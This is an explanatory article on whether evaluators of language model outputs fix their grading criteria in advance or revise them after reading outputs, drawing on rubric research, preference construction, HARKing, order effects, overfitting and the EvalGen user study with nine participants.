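# Fixed-in-advance and revised-after-viewing criteria in human evaluation of language model outputs

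## What it means to fix or revise evaluation criteria

A large language model produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Some replies are easy to check, since a sum has one right answer and a program either runs or crashes. But many requests are open-ended. A question about diabetes and breakfast cereal has many acceptable answers and many poor ones, and there is no answer key to separate them. Someone has to judge the reply using criteria, which are statements to check it against, such as "states the sugar content".

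Evaluators usually start with a prompt and several outputs for it, from one system or from competing ones. An evaluator writes a rubric, which is the set of criteria for that task with any weights and scoring levels. Then a person records which criteria each output meets. A second language model can do this instead, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the rubric to educational testing and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. Atomic rubrics can be very large. For the HealthBench test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations.

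A priori criteria are those an evaluator derives from the task or prompt alone, before seeing any output. A posteriori criteria are those the evaluator adds or rewords after reading outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) used the terms this way in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, for which they interviewed people before and after showing them three model answers. In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways that models write rubrics: deductive construction, which starts from the task description, and inductive construction, which starts from sample outputs.

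### Four things that can change

"Changing the criteria" is a loose phrase. It covers at least four different changes, and the ordinary scoring formula helps to keep them apart. In the version that *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives, an output y for a prompt x receives the score

s(x, y) = w₁·v(x, y, c₁) + w₂·v(x, y, c₂) + … + wₙ·v(x, y, cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the criteria. The verdict v is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets the criterion and 0 if not. The weights w are never negative and sum to 1, so the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

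An evaluator can add or remove criteria, or change their weights. An evaluator can also change what a criterion means without changing its wording, so that "states the sugar content" comes to cover "high in sugar" as well as "12 grams". Leniency, which is how generously someone scores under the same criteria and weights, can change too. Meaning and leniency are both part of v, and a record of verdicts often doesn't show which one changed. Someone who starts to pass "about a tablespoon of sugar" may have redefined "states" or may have become more lenient. A rough test is to look at the other criteria, because a new meaning affects one criterion, while new leniency should affect most of them.

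Health researchers ran into the same problem with patients who rate their own condition, and they call it response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in scores that is not fully explained by change in the thing measured. One cause is recalibration, which corresponds to a change in leniency. For example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then experiences the far worse pain of renal colic and rates the same back pain at 3. Reprioritization, where some parts of life come to count for more, corresponds to a change in weights. Reconceptualization corresponds to a change in meaning and sometimes in the list of criteria itself, as when a person who has had depression begins to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

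The four changes do not affect scores equally. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had model judges grade security reports in which the researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. Grading the same reports, the same judge passed about 96% of the correct ones with a hand-written checklist and about 4% with a model-written checklist. The model-written checklist included items the task did not require, such as advice to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge model moved these rates by only a few points. All the judges came from one model family, so the small effect of the judge is less certain than the large effect of the rubric. The judges also disagreed more when the criteria were vague. On a generic five-point scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, one judge passed 12.5% of correct reports and another passed 79.2%.

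Changing the weights of criteria made little difference to model rankings in the one case available. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, tripled the weights in one category of criteria at a time, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

Leniency is the hardest of the four to see, because nothing on paper changes. One way to estimate it is a many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. The model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses one score over the score just below it:

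log-odds = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The terms are the quality of the summary (θ), the severity of the rater (ρ), the difficulty of the dimension (δ) and the height of that step on the scale (τ). The formula thus separates a rater's harshness from a summary's quality. But adding the same amount to every θ and every ρ leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. If all raters grow stricter together, the effect therefore can't be distinguished from a decline in the summaries unless some of the items are known not to have changed.

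*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and may vote that both are bad. Among 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This looks like falling leniency, though the votes can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading. The voters also had no written rubric, so some of them may have been applying new criteria of their own.

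### What can happen to one criterion

When the rubrics from before and after viewing are compared, each criterion can be classed as kept, refined, dropped or added. A criterion is kept if its wording and meaning are unchanged, and refined if the evaluator has clarified, tightened or loosened it but it still concerns the same requirement. It is dropped if it appears only in the earlier rubric, and added if it appears only in the later one. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses similar labels (invariant, target change, weight change, dropped and added) to match criteria across two versions of a prompt. Its instructions allow a model to clarify a criterion's wording, but not to add a requirement or weaken one that the output failed to meet. Human evaluators work under no such rule, so their refinements can include loosening a criterion.

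An evaluator reinforces the original rubric by keeping a criterion, or by refining it without losing its requirement. Adding a criterion extends the rubric, and also reinforces it if the new criterion serves the same purpose as an existing one. For example, "gives sugar per serving" serves the same purpose as "states the sugar content", while "has a friendly tone" introduces a new one. An evaluator replaces a criterion by substituting a different requirement, or by rewording it so much that the old requirement is gone.

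Comparing the wording of a criterion before and after revision does not always show whether it was refined or replaced. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, one check was an open question about whether the security report mentioned every other real weakness. A model revising the rubric turned this question into a closed list of expected weaknesses. The check still covered the same subject, but the change counts as a replacement because, over the whole revision, the rubric's catch rate for omissions that nobody had anticipated fell from 100% to 25%.

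Dropping a criterion can change a rubric less than it appears to. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a rubric for chatbot conversations with simulated users in distress. The rubric began with nine hand-written dimensions. Two were dropped because their scores nearly duplicated those of other dimensions, so the standard changed little. An automated procedure later wrote four new dimensions, which changed what the rubric measures more seriously.

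### An invented example

Every answer and number in this example is invented. The prompt asks whether a sweetened breakfast cereal suits someone with prediabetes. Two systems, A and B, give five answers each. Before reading any of them, the evaluator writes three criteria:

1. States the added sugar in grams.
2. States the fibre content.
3. Suggests a lower-sugar alternative.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so even small error rates in individual checks can cause many correct answers to fail. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct answers will pass all ten.

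The evaluator then reads the ten answers. Most of System B's answers call the sugar "high" and give no figure. The evaluator decides that a shopper would understand this well enough, and changes the first criterion to "states the added sugar, in grams or in plain words". The evaluator is also annoyed by answers that don't give a verdict until the last paragraph, and adds a fourth criterion, "says in the first sentence whether the cereal is a good choice".

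| Answer | Sugar in grams | Sugar in grams or words | Fibre | Alternative | Verdict first | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| A2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | pass | fail |
| A3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | pass | fail |
| A4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| A5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | fail | fail |
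| B1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| B2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | fail | pass |
| B3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | fail | pass |
| B4 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | fail | pass |
| B5 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | fail | fail |

The two revisions raise the overall pass rate only from 50% to 60%, but they reduce System A's passes from four to two and increase System B's from one to four. System B now ranks above System A, even though no output has changed.

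| Rubric | System A | System B | All ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three criteria | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% |
| Sugar criterion loosened, nothing added | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Verdict criterion added, nothing loosened | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 30% |
| Both revisions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 60% |

The order reverses only when both revisions are made. Loosening the sugar criterion alone produces a tie, and adding the verdict criterion alone leaves System A ahead. The order also reverses if the score is the share of criteria met, instead of requiring every criterion to pass. System A then falls from 93% to 80%, and System B rises from 67% to 95%. Changing the weights would have had less effect. Tripling the weight on fibre in the original rubric narrows the gap, but System A still leads by 88% to 80%.

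The evaluator kept two criteria, refined one, added one and dropped none, yet the other system wins under the revised rubric. Whether a revision reinforces the original rubric is therefore separate from how much it changes the scores.

### A standard already held, or one taken from the outputs

Both revisions in the example are reasonable, but both also describe System B's answers. The evaluator may always have wanted a plain verdict at the top and noticed only after seeing a buried one, or may have had no preference before reading the answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift" for the way grading outputs changes people's grading criteria. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of what they saw in their own interviews was genuine drift and how much was a response to the particular outputs on the screen.

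Research on judgment gives some reason to think that revised criteria come from the outputs themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. For instance, people may choose one option in a direct comparison and then give the rejected option a higher numerical rating. If criteria work the same way, an evaluator may have no finished standard to discover. A standard that the evaluator already held should emerge whichever outputs come first and continue to apply to the next batch, whereas a standard taken from the outputs should vary with them.

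How to compare models over time depends on which account is right. If evaluators discover what they wanted all along, the revised rubric is a better measure of the same thing, and they can use it to rescore the old outputs. If the tasks have changed too, they can also run one unchanged model on both versions of the test. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of a test of workplace agents and 57% after corrections to some of the tasks and to the grading, a gain due entirely to changes in the benchmark. If evaluators instead take their standard from whatever they have just read, rescoring helps little, because the standard changes with each generation of models and older models lose marks for lacking features that nobody had thought to want.

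The choice of criteria matters more in training, because developers use human judgments and rubrics to reward some outputs over others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that labels of acceptability from different periods mix different standards, because a voter in 2024 would have been more likely to reject an answer that a comparable voter accepted in 2023. When criteria are taken from outputs, a model's habits also shape the criteria, which then reward those habits. A developer who trained on the revised cereal rubric would teach the next model to answer like System B. That would be an improvement if the evaluator had wanted such answers all along. Otherwise, the change would only reflect which ten answers the evaluator happened to see.

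## Arguments for and against changing criteria after seeing outputs

Teachers debated preset criteria long before anyone applied them to language models. University lecturers often hand out a list of criteria with an assignment and then mark the work against it. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the education researcher Sadler (2009) argued that such lists produce the wrong grade for some works, however carefully lecturers write them. Sadler was writing about essays, designs, clinical consultations and other tasks with no single right answer, so much of the argument also applies to open-ended prompts.

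### What a preset list leaves out

Any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler cites a collection of more than 50, and even that was incomplete. The more works an assessor marks with a short list, the more likely one of them has an important quality or fault that the list doesn't cover. A longer list helps only up to a point, because experienced assessors respond to some qualities they can't put into words, and because qualities interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, any of which can make a work better or worse in ways that its separate scores don't reflect.

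Sadler describes problems with fixed criteria that many academics recognised from their own marking. For example, an assessor may find a piece of work brilliant even though its scores on the separate criteria don't add up to a top grade. Sometimes the assessor can name the quality that made the difference, but it isn't on the list. Sadler calls this an "emergent" criterion. The rules forbid counting it, because a published list is in effect a promise to students that nothing else will count. Assessors commonly respond by adjusting the scores on the listed criteria until the total gives the grade they think the work deserves. Fixing a rubric in advance therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed standard, since evaluators can still change how they apply it.

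Sadler proposes a two-part test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a poor work that is strong on all of them. The original three criteria for the cereal question fail this test, because an answer could state the sugar and fibre content, suggest an alternative, and then tell the reader that people with prediabetes can eat as much sugar as they like. An evaluator can think of that answer without seeing any real outputs, so supporters of fixed criteria can use the test to improve the list beforehand, at least against faults that people can imagine.

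Sadler also gives the case for preset criteria: students know what to aim for, the same template applies to everyone, and the teacher's unstated tastes have less influence. The first benefit doesn't really carry over to language models, which usually get no advance notice of the rubric, but anyone comparing two systems does need the same template for both. A more serious difficulty with revising criteria is that assessors can find gaps in a list only by comparing it with their overall judgment, which is also flawed. A mediocre essay tends to get a lower grade after a run of excellent ones, and assessors can become steadily more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. Sadler accepts that no independent measure of the true grade exists, so conversations with assessors can show that they trust their overall judgment more than the list, but not whether that trust is justified.

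Sadler proposes judging the work as a whole and letting criteria emerge in the process, rather than rewriting the list. An evaluator who adds a fourth criterion to the cereal rubric still has a short list with the same weakness.

### Preferences that form during judging

Sadler assumes, for the sake of argument, that each work has a true grade. Research on constructed preferences casts doubt on this. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews the evidence and finds that it mostly supports the view that people form preferences only when asked, rather than reporting ones they already have.

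Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but they set a higher minimum selling price for the second about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

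The economists Grether and Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by adding special incentives and having economists run the study, in case the presence of psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. In the other 90%, people's answers depended on whether they had to choose between options or price them.

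People may express different preferences when they write criteria from a prompt than when they grade real outputs. Timing alone doesn't make either set of preferences more authoritative. A supporter of fixed criteria could say that if there is no true standard to find, evaluators should at least apply the same one to every output.

Preferences can also become stable. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. Evaluators get plenty of repetition, but they can't learn from grading alone whether their criteria served users well. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested gentler conditions by having 84 students judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned for enduring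 them. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between pairs, either with one option plainly better or with a real trade-off. Preferences developed and stabilised fastest in the group that faced real trade-offs.

This suggests that evaluators should revise their criteria early, while comparing outputs that are good in different ways, and then stop revising them. But the noises had only three attributes, and the experimenters had chosen them. A new batch of text can have a quality that the evaluator has never had to weigh.

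### The comparison with case law

Shankar and colleagues compare their participants' criteria to legal standards that courts refine one case at a time, and argue that more grading time would not necessarily have settled those criteria. One participant remarked that people know a bad output when they see it, which echoes a 1964 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. Shankar and colleagues cite the law scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defended this kind of judging. He argued that a subjective decision need not be irrational, and that a judge can reasonably say "This is the best I can do now" and keep thinking. Shankar and colleagues also ask whether there is a correct set of labels for evaluators to collect at all, or whether checking an evaluation is always unfinished.

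The comparison is useful, but judges work under constraints that evaluators mostly lack. They write down their reasons, they must take account of precedent, and higher courts can overrule them. Stewart's remark is a poor model in this respect because it contains no test that the next judge could apply. In 1973 the Court adopted a written three-part test for obscenity instead. Courts also don't normally reopen every old judgment when a standard changes, whereas an evaluator comparing systems has to regrade the earlier outputs. The legal example supports revising criteria if evaluators record what changed, which output prompted the change and why, and then regrade.

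### Hypotheses written after the results

Changing criteria after seeing outputs looks very similar to HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known," which scientists usually regard as bad practice. Kerr (1998) coined the term and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come first. An evaluator does the same by adding the verdict-first criterion after reading the cereal answers and then publishing the rubric as if it had been written before them. The harms Kerr listed include turning chance findings into theories that are hard to get rid of, and failing to report what didn't work. Evaluators risk the second when they quietly drop criteria on which the systems did equally well. Kerr suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but conceded that the question was open.

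Kerr's definition of HARKing requires concealment, so an evaluator who says openly which criteria came later isn't HARKing. But that evaluator can still count the same evidence twice. Rubin (2022) explains in *The Costs of HARKing* that if a result is a researcher's only reason for believing a hypothesis, it can't also count as further support for that hypothesis. Likewise, if System B's answers are the evaluator's only reason for wanting answers to give the verdict first, B's high score on that criterion is no evidence that B is good.

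Rubin nevertheless thinks critics have overstated the problem, and gives the example of a researcher who asks some students to eat an apple every day, measures many possible effects, and finds that their mood improves. The researcher then searches the literature and finds an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood, along with evidence that apples contain a lot of it. The hypothesis that apples improve mood now has a basis apart from the new result, so the result can test it, even though the result prompted the search. A criterion added after seeing outputs can also have a separate basis. For example, an evaluator might notice that one answer ignores portion size and then find that older dietary guidance treats portion size as essential.

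Kerr objected that, because of hindsight bias, people who know a result may be unable to work out how plausible the hypothesis would have seemed without it. Rubin replies that scientists have to give public reasons, which others can check whatever the researcher privately feels. That is a good answer for a single criterion, but it doesn't address selection among many. Dietary guidance could support dozens of criteria, and the outputs influence which ones the evaluator thinks to look up. An online summary of *The costs of HARKing* illustrates the practice with a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the bullet holes. A selective evaluator doesn't need to invent criteria, because many good ones may already exist, and can report only those the outputs meet. Researchers have used hiring experiments to examine a related danger, that people who favour a candidate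 will choose criteria which that candidate happens to meet.

### How reading order can change the criteria

An evaluator with no favourite can still end up with different criteria depending on which outputs come last. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model that shows how. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the situation it covers, in which people receive information one piece at a time and give an estimate after each piece. Evaluators who grade outputs one by one are in much the same position. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the updating rule, which in words is

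new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

Belief ranges from 0 to 1, and evidence from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). A person compares the new evidence with a reference point, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds the result to their current belief. The new belief is then the starting point for the next piece of evidence. The reference point is 0 in the simplest version and higher in a stricter one, where weak support can lower a belief because the person expected something stronger.

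The weight given to evidence depends on the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect. A stronger belief falls more after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence. In a simple version, the weight equals the belief when the evidence is negative and 1 minus the belief when it is positive.

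Suppose an evaluator is undecided, at 0.5, about whether answers about cereal should have to give the verdict first. One output puts its verdict where most shoppers would miss it, which counts as 0.6 in favour of the criterion. Another gives its verdict late but builds up to it so clearly that the delay does no harm, which counts as 0.6 against.

| Reading order | After one output | After both outputs |
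|---|---|---|
| Buried verdict, then clear late verdict | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Clear late verdict, then buried verdict | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

If the evaluator adds the criterion whenever belief ends above 0.5, the same two outputs lead to different rubrics depending on their order. Order matters here only because the weight changes. With a constant weight of 0.5, belief returns to 0.5 either way. Order also makes no difference when all the evidence points in the same direction, so two outputs that favour the criterion by 0.6 and 0.2 bring belief to 0.84 in either order.

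Experiments support the main prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people gave too much weight to the latest evidence when the evidence was mixed, and that the effect grew as the pieces differed more in value. Training people to understand the task did not remove the effect. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants watched beads being drawn and judged which hidden box they came from. After eight beads, their estimates leaned towards the beads drawn last. The study attributes this bias to people underweighting what they already believed, so the contrast effect is not the only possible explanation.

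Evidence from people judging which box a bead came from applies only indirectly to rubrics, because deciding what an answer ought to contain is a different task. Evaluators can also guard against order effects with simple precautions, such as shuffling the outputs or rereading the early ones before changing any criteria. Writing criteria in advance prevents the reading order from changing the list, but the order can still affect how strictly an evaluator applies it. Sadler saw little reason to think that judgments on individual criteria escape the biases that affect overall grades.

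### Overfitting and the missing criterion

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches accidental features of the data used to build it and then does worse on new data. A rubric can overfit in the same way. Szymanski and colleagues raise this danger for criteria that language models write after seeing flawed answers, but it also applies to criteria that people write.

Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, each give one answer to a prompt, and each answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of 20 reasonable criteria. The chance that A meets a given criterion and B misses it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so on average A alone meets five criteria, B alone meets another five, and the other ten don't separate the systems. An evaluator who sees the answers and then chooses only the five criteria that A alone meets will score A at 100% and B at 0%. Finding such criteria doesn't take unusual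 luck, since A alone will meet at least three about 91% of the time.

Few evaluators would do this on purpose, but milder selection also distorts the result. Suppose the evaluator fixes five criteria beforehand, reads both answers, prefers A's, and then adds two criteria that only A meets. On average, A will meet 4.5 of the seven criteria (64%) and B will meet 2.5 (36%).

The error shrinks as the evaluator reads more outputs. If each system answers ten prompts and the evaluator keeps the five criteria on which A is furthest ahead, A's expected lead is about 27 percentage points. With 100 prompts, it is about 9. If the evaluator applies the same five criteria to fresh outputs, the expected lead is zero, because A has no real advantage on any criterion.

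The opposite error comes from a missing criterion. Suppose 30% of the cereal answers take their figures from a version of the product sold in another country. The evaluator fixed the original three criteria before anyone thought of this, and every answer meets them, so the reported pass rate is 100% when the true rate is 70%. Scoring more outputs with the same rubric doesn't help, because a thousand answers would also score 100%. An evaluator who can revise the criteria has a good chance of catching the fault, since a random sample of ten outputs will include at least one example 97% of the time. The fixed rubric still ranks the two systems correctly if both make this mistake equally often, but it misses a real difference if only one does.

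A sensible compromise is to read one batch, revise the rubric, freeze it and then score a fresh batch. The two equal systems would then score about 50% each, and the faulty cereal answers would lower the pass rate to about 70%. This works only if the first batch is representative. Shankar and colleagues list ensuring this as an open problem, along with extending revised criteria to outputs that nobody has graded yet.

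Testing on new outputs can show that a difference between systems is real, but not that it matters. If System A usually opens with a verdict, it will keep its advantage in the new batch on a criterion that rewards doing so. The evaluator also needs the kind of reason Rubin asks for, one that doesn't depend on the outputs. Such a reason can't rule out that the evaluator picked a criterion on which one system happened to score well, because all 20 criteria in the invented case were reasonable. A late criterion therefore needs both a separate justification and a test on new outputs.

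### What each argument predicts

Most of these arguments come from writing on subjects other than language models. The table lists what each one implies for evaluators who revise their criteria.

| Argument | Do criteria settle? | Do evaluators converge? | Do revised criteria carry over to unseen outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset lists are incomplete | Additions slow down but never stop | More on overall verdicts than on criteria | Yes, but unusual outputs need further criteria |
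| Preferences form with experience | Yes, after enough hard choices | Only if their experience is similar | Yes, for familiar kinds of output |
| Standards develop case by case | Never fully | If they share a record of past decisions | Yes, until a new kind of output appears |
| Recent evidence counts too much | Not while outputs are mixed | Not if they read mixed outputs in different orders | Unreliably, because the last outputs read had too much influence |
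| Revised criteria overfit | No, they change with each batch | Only if they read the same outputs | No, the differences they show shrink |

Supporting or opposing revision does not determine whether someone expects criteria to settle. Hoeffler and Ariely give some reason to expect that they will. Shankar and colleagues favour revision but doubt that criteria will settle, because their participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and any change to the prompt or the model can start the process again. Replacing the model would be a good test. Evaluators who have learned which trade-offs they prefer should need few new criteria for the new model's outputs, provided these pose similar trade-offs.

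Szymanski and colleagues found that criteria from different sources converged after viewing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every source had seen the same outputs, and most of the arguments are compatible with convergence in that case. A comparison between evaluators who had read different outputs for the same prompt would be more useful. It would also have to compare the criteria themselves, since Sadler observed that assessors often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the separate criteria, partly because adding up many scores pushes totals towards the middle.

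Scoring unseen outputs is the most direct test of overfitting. Suppose a revised rubric puts System A 30 points ahead on the outputs that prompted the revision, but only 10 points ahead on a large new batch. The evaluator has found a real difference between the systems, but about two-thirds of the original lead came from fitting the criteria to the first set of outputs.

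## Observing practitioners as they grade: the EvalGen and EvalAssist studies

Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" after watching nine people grade a language model's outputs in 2024. The participants were trying out EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built to help developers write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. The tool's design limited which changes participants could make and which ones the researchers could see.

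### How EvalGen works

A developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs, and can then ask for suggested criteria, write some by hand, or grade at least five outputs first. GPT-4 generates the suggestions, which are yes-or-no criteria based on the prompt. The developer can edit, delete or add to them, and chooses whether to check each one with a short program, which is better for tasks like counting words, or a language model, which is better for tasks like judging tone.

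GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can note what is wrong with a bad one. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with these grades, leaving out any that fail too many good outputs. A "report card" then shows the developer how well the chosen checks match the grades.

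Thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades are quick to give but leave out a lot of detail. EvalGen treats an output with a thumbs-up as meeting every criterion, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. One participant said an output could fail some criteria but had to meet others, and these grades can't record that difference in weight. Shankar and colleagues also noted that three participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once.

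EvalGen also chooses which outputs to show. It uses the checks to estimate how likely each output is to be bad, and alternates between likely bad and likely good ones. Participants may therefore have seen more kinds of fault in their first few outputs than they would have in a random order, which would have given them more reasons to revise their criteria.

### Coverage, false failures and alignment

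Two measures compare a set of checks with a person's grades, and a third combines them:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all good outputs

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Here, "good" and "bad" refer to the person's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, so low coverage or a high false failure rate makes it low. For example, checks that fail every output have perfect coverage but an alignment of zero.

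Before the user study, Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on descriptions that a model had written for 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all 100 and found 49 bad. EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions (a coverage of 0.73) and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.39). Alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, was about 66%. SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human help, used nine checks and reached 54%. On a second task, extracting information from 84 records of doctor-patient calls, both tools reached 48%, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five.

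These scores are modest, since checks that failed half of all outputs at random would have an alignment of about 50%. Random checks would also wrongly fail half the good outputs, though, compared with 10% on the medical task. The comparison also can't show whether criteria written in advance work worse than revised ones, because the same research team chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs.

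Criteria drift is a problem for the alignment measure, which treats all of a person's grades as equally valid. Suppose someone grades ten outputs strictly, relaxes one criterion, and then grades ten more. In each group of ten, four outputs meet the strict version, three meet only the relaxed version, and three meet neither. The person therefore grades 11 outputs good and 9 bad. A perfect check for the relaxed criterion catches only six of the nine bad outputs, because the other three were graded bad under the strict version alone, and its alignment is 80%. A perfect check for the strict criterion catches all nine but wrongly fails three good outputs, for an alignment of 84%. Each check does what the person wanted at some point, yet both appear faulty, and the outdated one scores higher. If the person regrades the first ten outputs by the relaxed criterion, the relaxed check's alignment rises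 to 100%. Several participants did change earlier grades.

### What the nine participants did

Shankar and colleagues recruited participants with a Twitter post asking for people interested in "who validates the validators", and took the first nine who had experience building products with language models. The nine included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen on a video call while thinking aloud, and then answered questions in a short interview.

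The researchers supplied a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, had to pick out up to three well-known "entities", such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt included instructions not to invent entities or extract hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched the task to judging the sentiment of tweets.

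All nine participants began by looking over the table of 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded 5 to 10 outputs first. They typically deleted some of the suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Then they graded more outputs. Some stopped after 10, and others continued for up to ten minutes. Three reopened the tool to revise their criteria further, and more than half said they would have liked to revise more.

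No participant in the EvalGen study wrote criteria without first glancing at the outputs, and GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of most criteria. Some later changes may have been participants replacing GPT-4's wording with standards they already held. This is unlikely to explain all the changes, because eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted.

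### Two kinds of drift

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. This was awkward in EvalGen because they had to finish the round and start again before adding any. One of the two participants who graded first said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A different participant, who had started with suggested criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

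The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they gave a thumbs-down to any output with an entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They were changing the meaning of one requirement rather than becoming more lenient in general. The change could have a large effect on scores. If each entity had an independent 90% chance of being a proper noun, 73% of outputs with three entities would pass the original criterion and 97% would pass the relaxed one.

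Shankar and colleagues describe such changes as fitting the criteria to the model's behaviour. The participants may have realised that their first version was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to a common fault. The study can't show which, because nobody asked whether the product's users would mind an occasional common noun.

The hashtag criterion caused a different problem. One participant noticed that some outputs repeated hashtags such as "#justdoit", while others dropped the symbol and wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". Two other participants disagreed about whether dropping the symbol was acceptable. One didn't want the model to extract Nike at all if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which only looked for the "#" character. It matched the grades of the participant who wanted "Nike"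 but not the other's, and more grading couldn't have fixed this, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

This case is weaker evidence that criteria depend on outputs. The instruction not to extract hashtags was ambiguous, and a careful reader could have noticed that without seeing any outputs. Seeing them made the ambiguity obvious, but participants still resolved it differently. They also disagreed about whether "Nike Shoes" was as good as "Nike". People who grade outputs for the same prompt therefore don't necessarily settle on the same criteria.

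One participant's plan for setting a length limit shows more clearly how criteria can depend on outputs. The participant would have plotted the word counts for a whole batch and checked whether outputs of unusual length had other faults, such as rambling. Because this limit would be explicitly based on the outputs, a wordier model could lead to a different limit.

### Consistent grades and mixed ratings

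One of the participants who had relaxed the proper-noun criterion later gave a thumbs-down to two outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues say this may be good labelling practice but is bad for alignment, because EvalGen then selects checks to match a standard the person no longer holds. It also shows that consistent grades don't prove that a person's standard has stayed the same. The grades alone would have shown no drift in those two cases, and the researchers knew about it only because the participant was thinking aloud.

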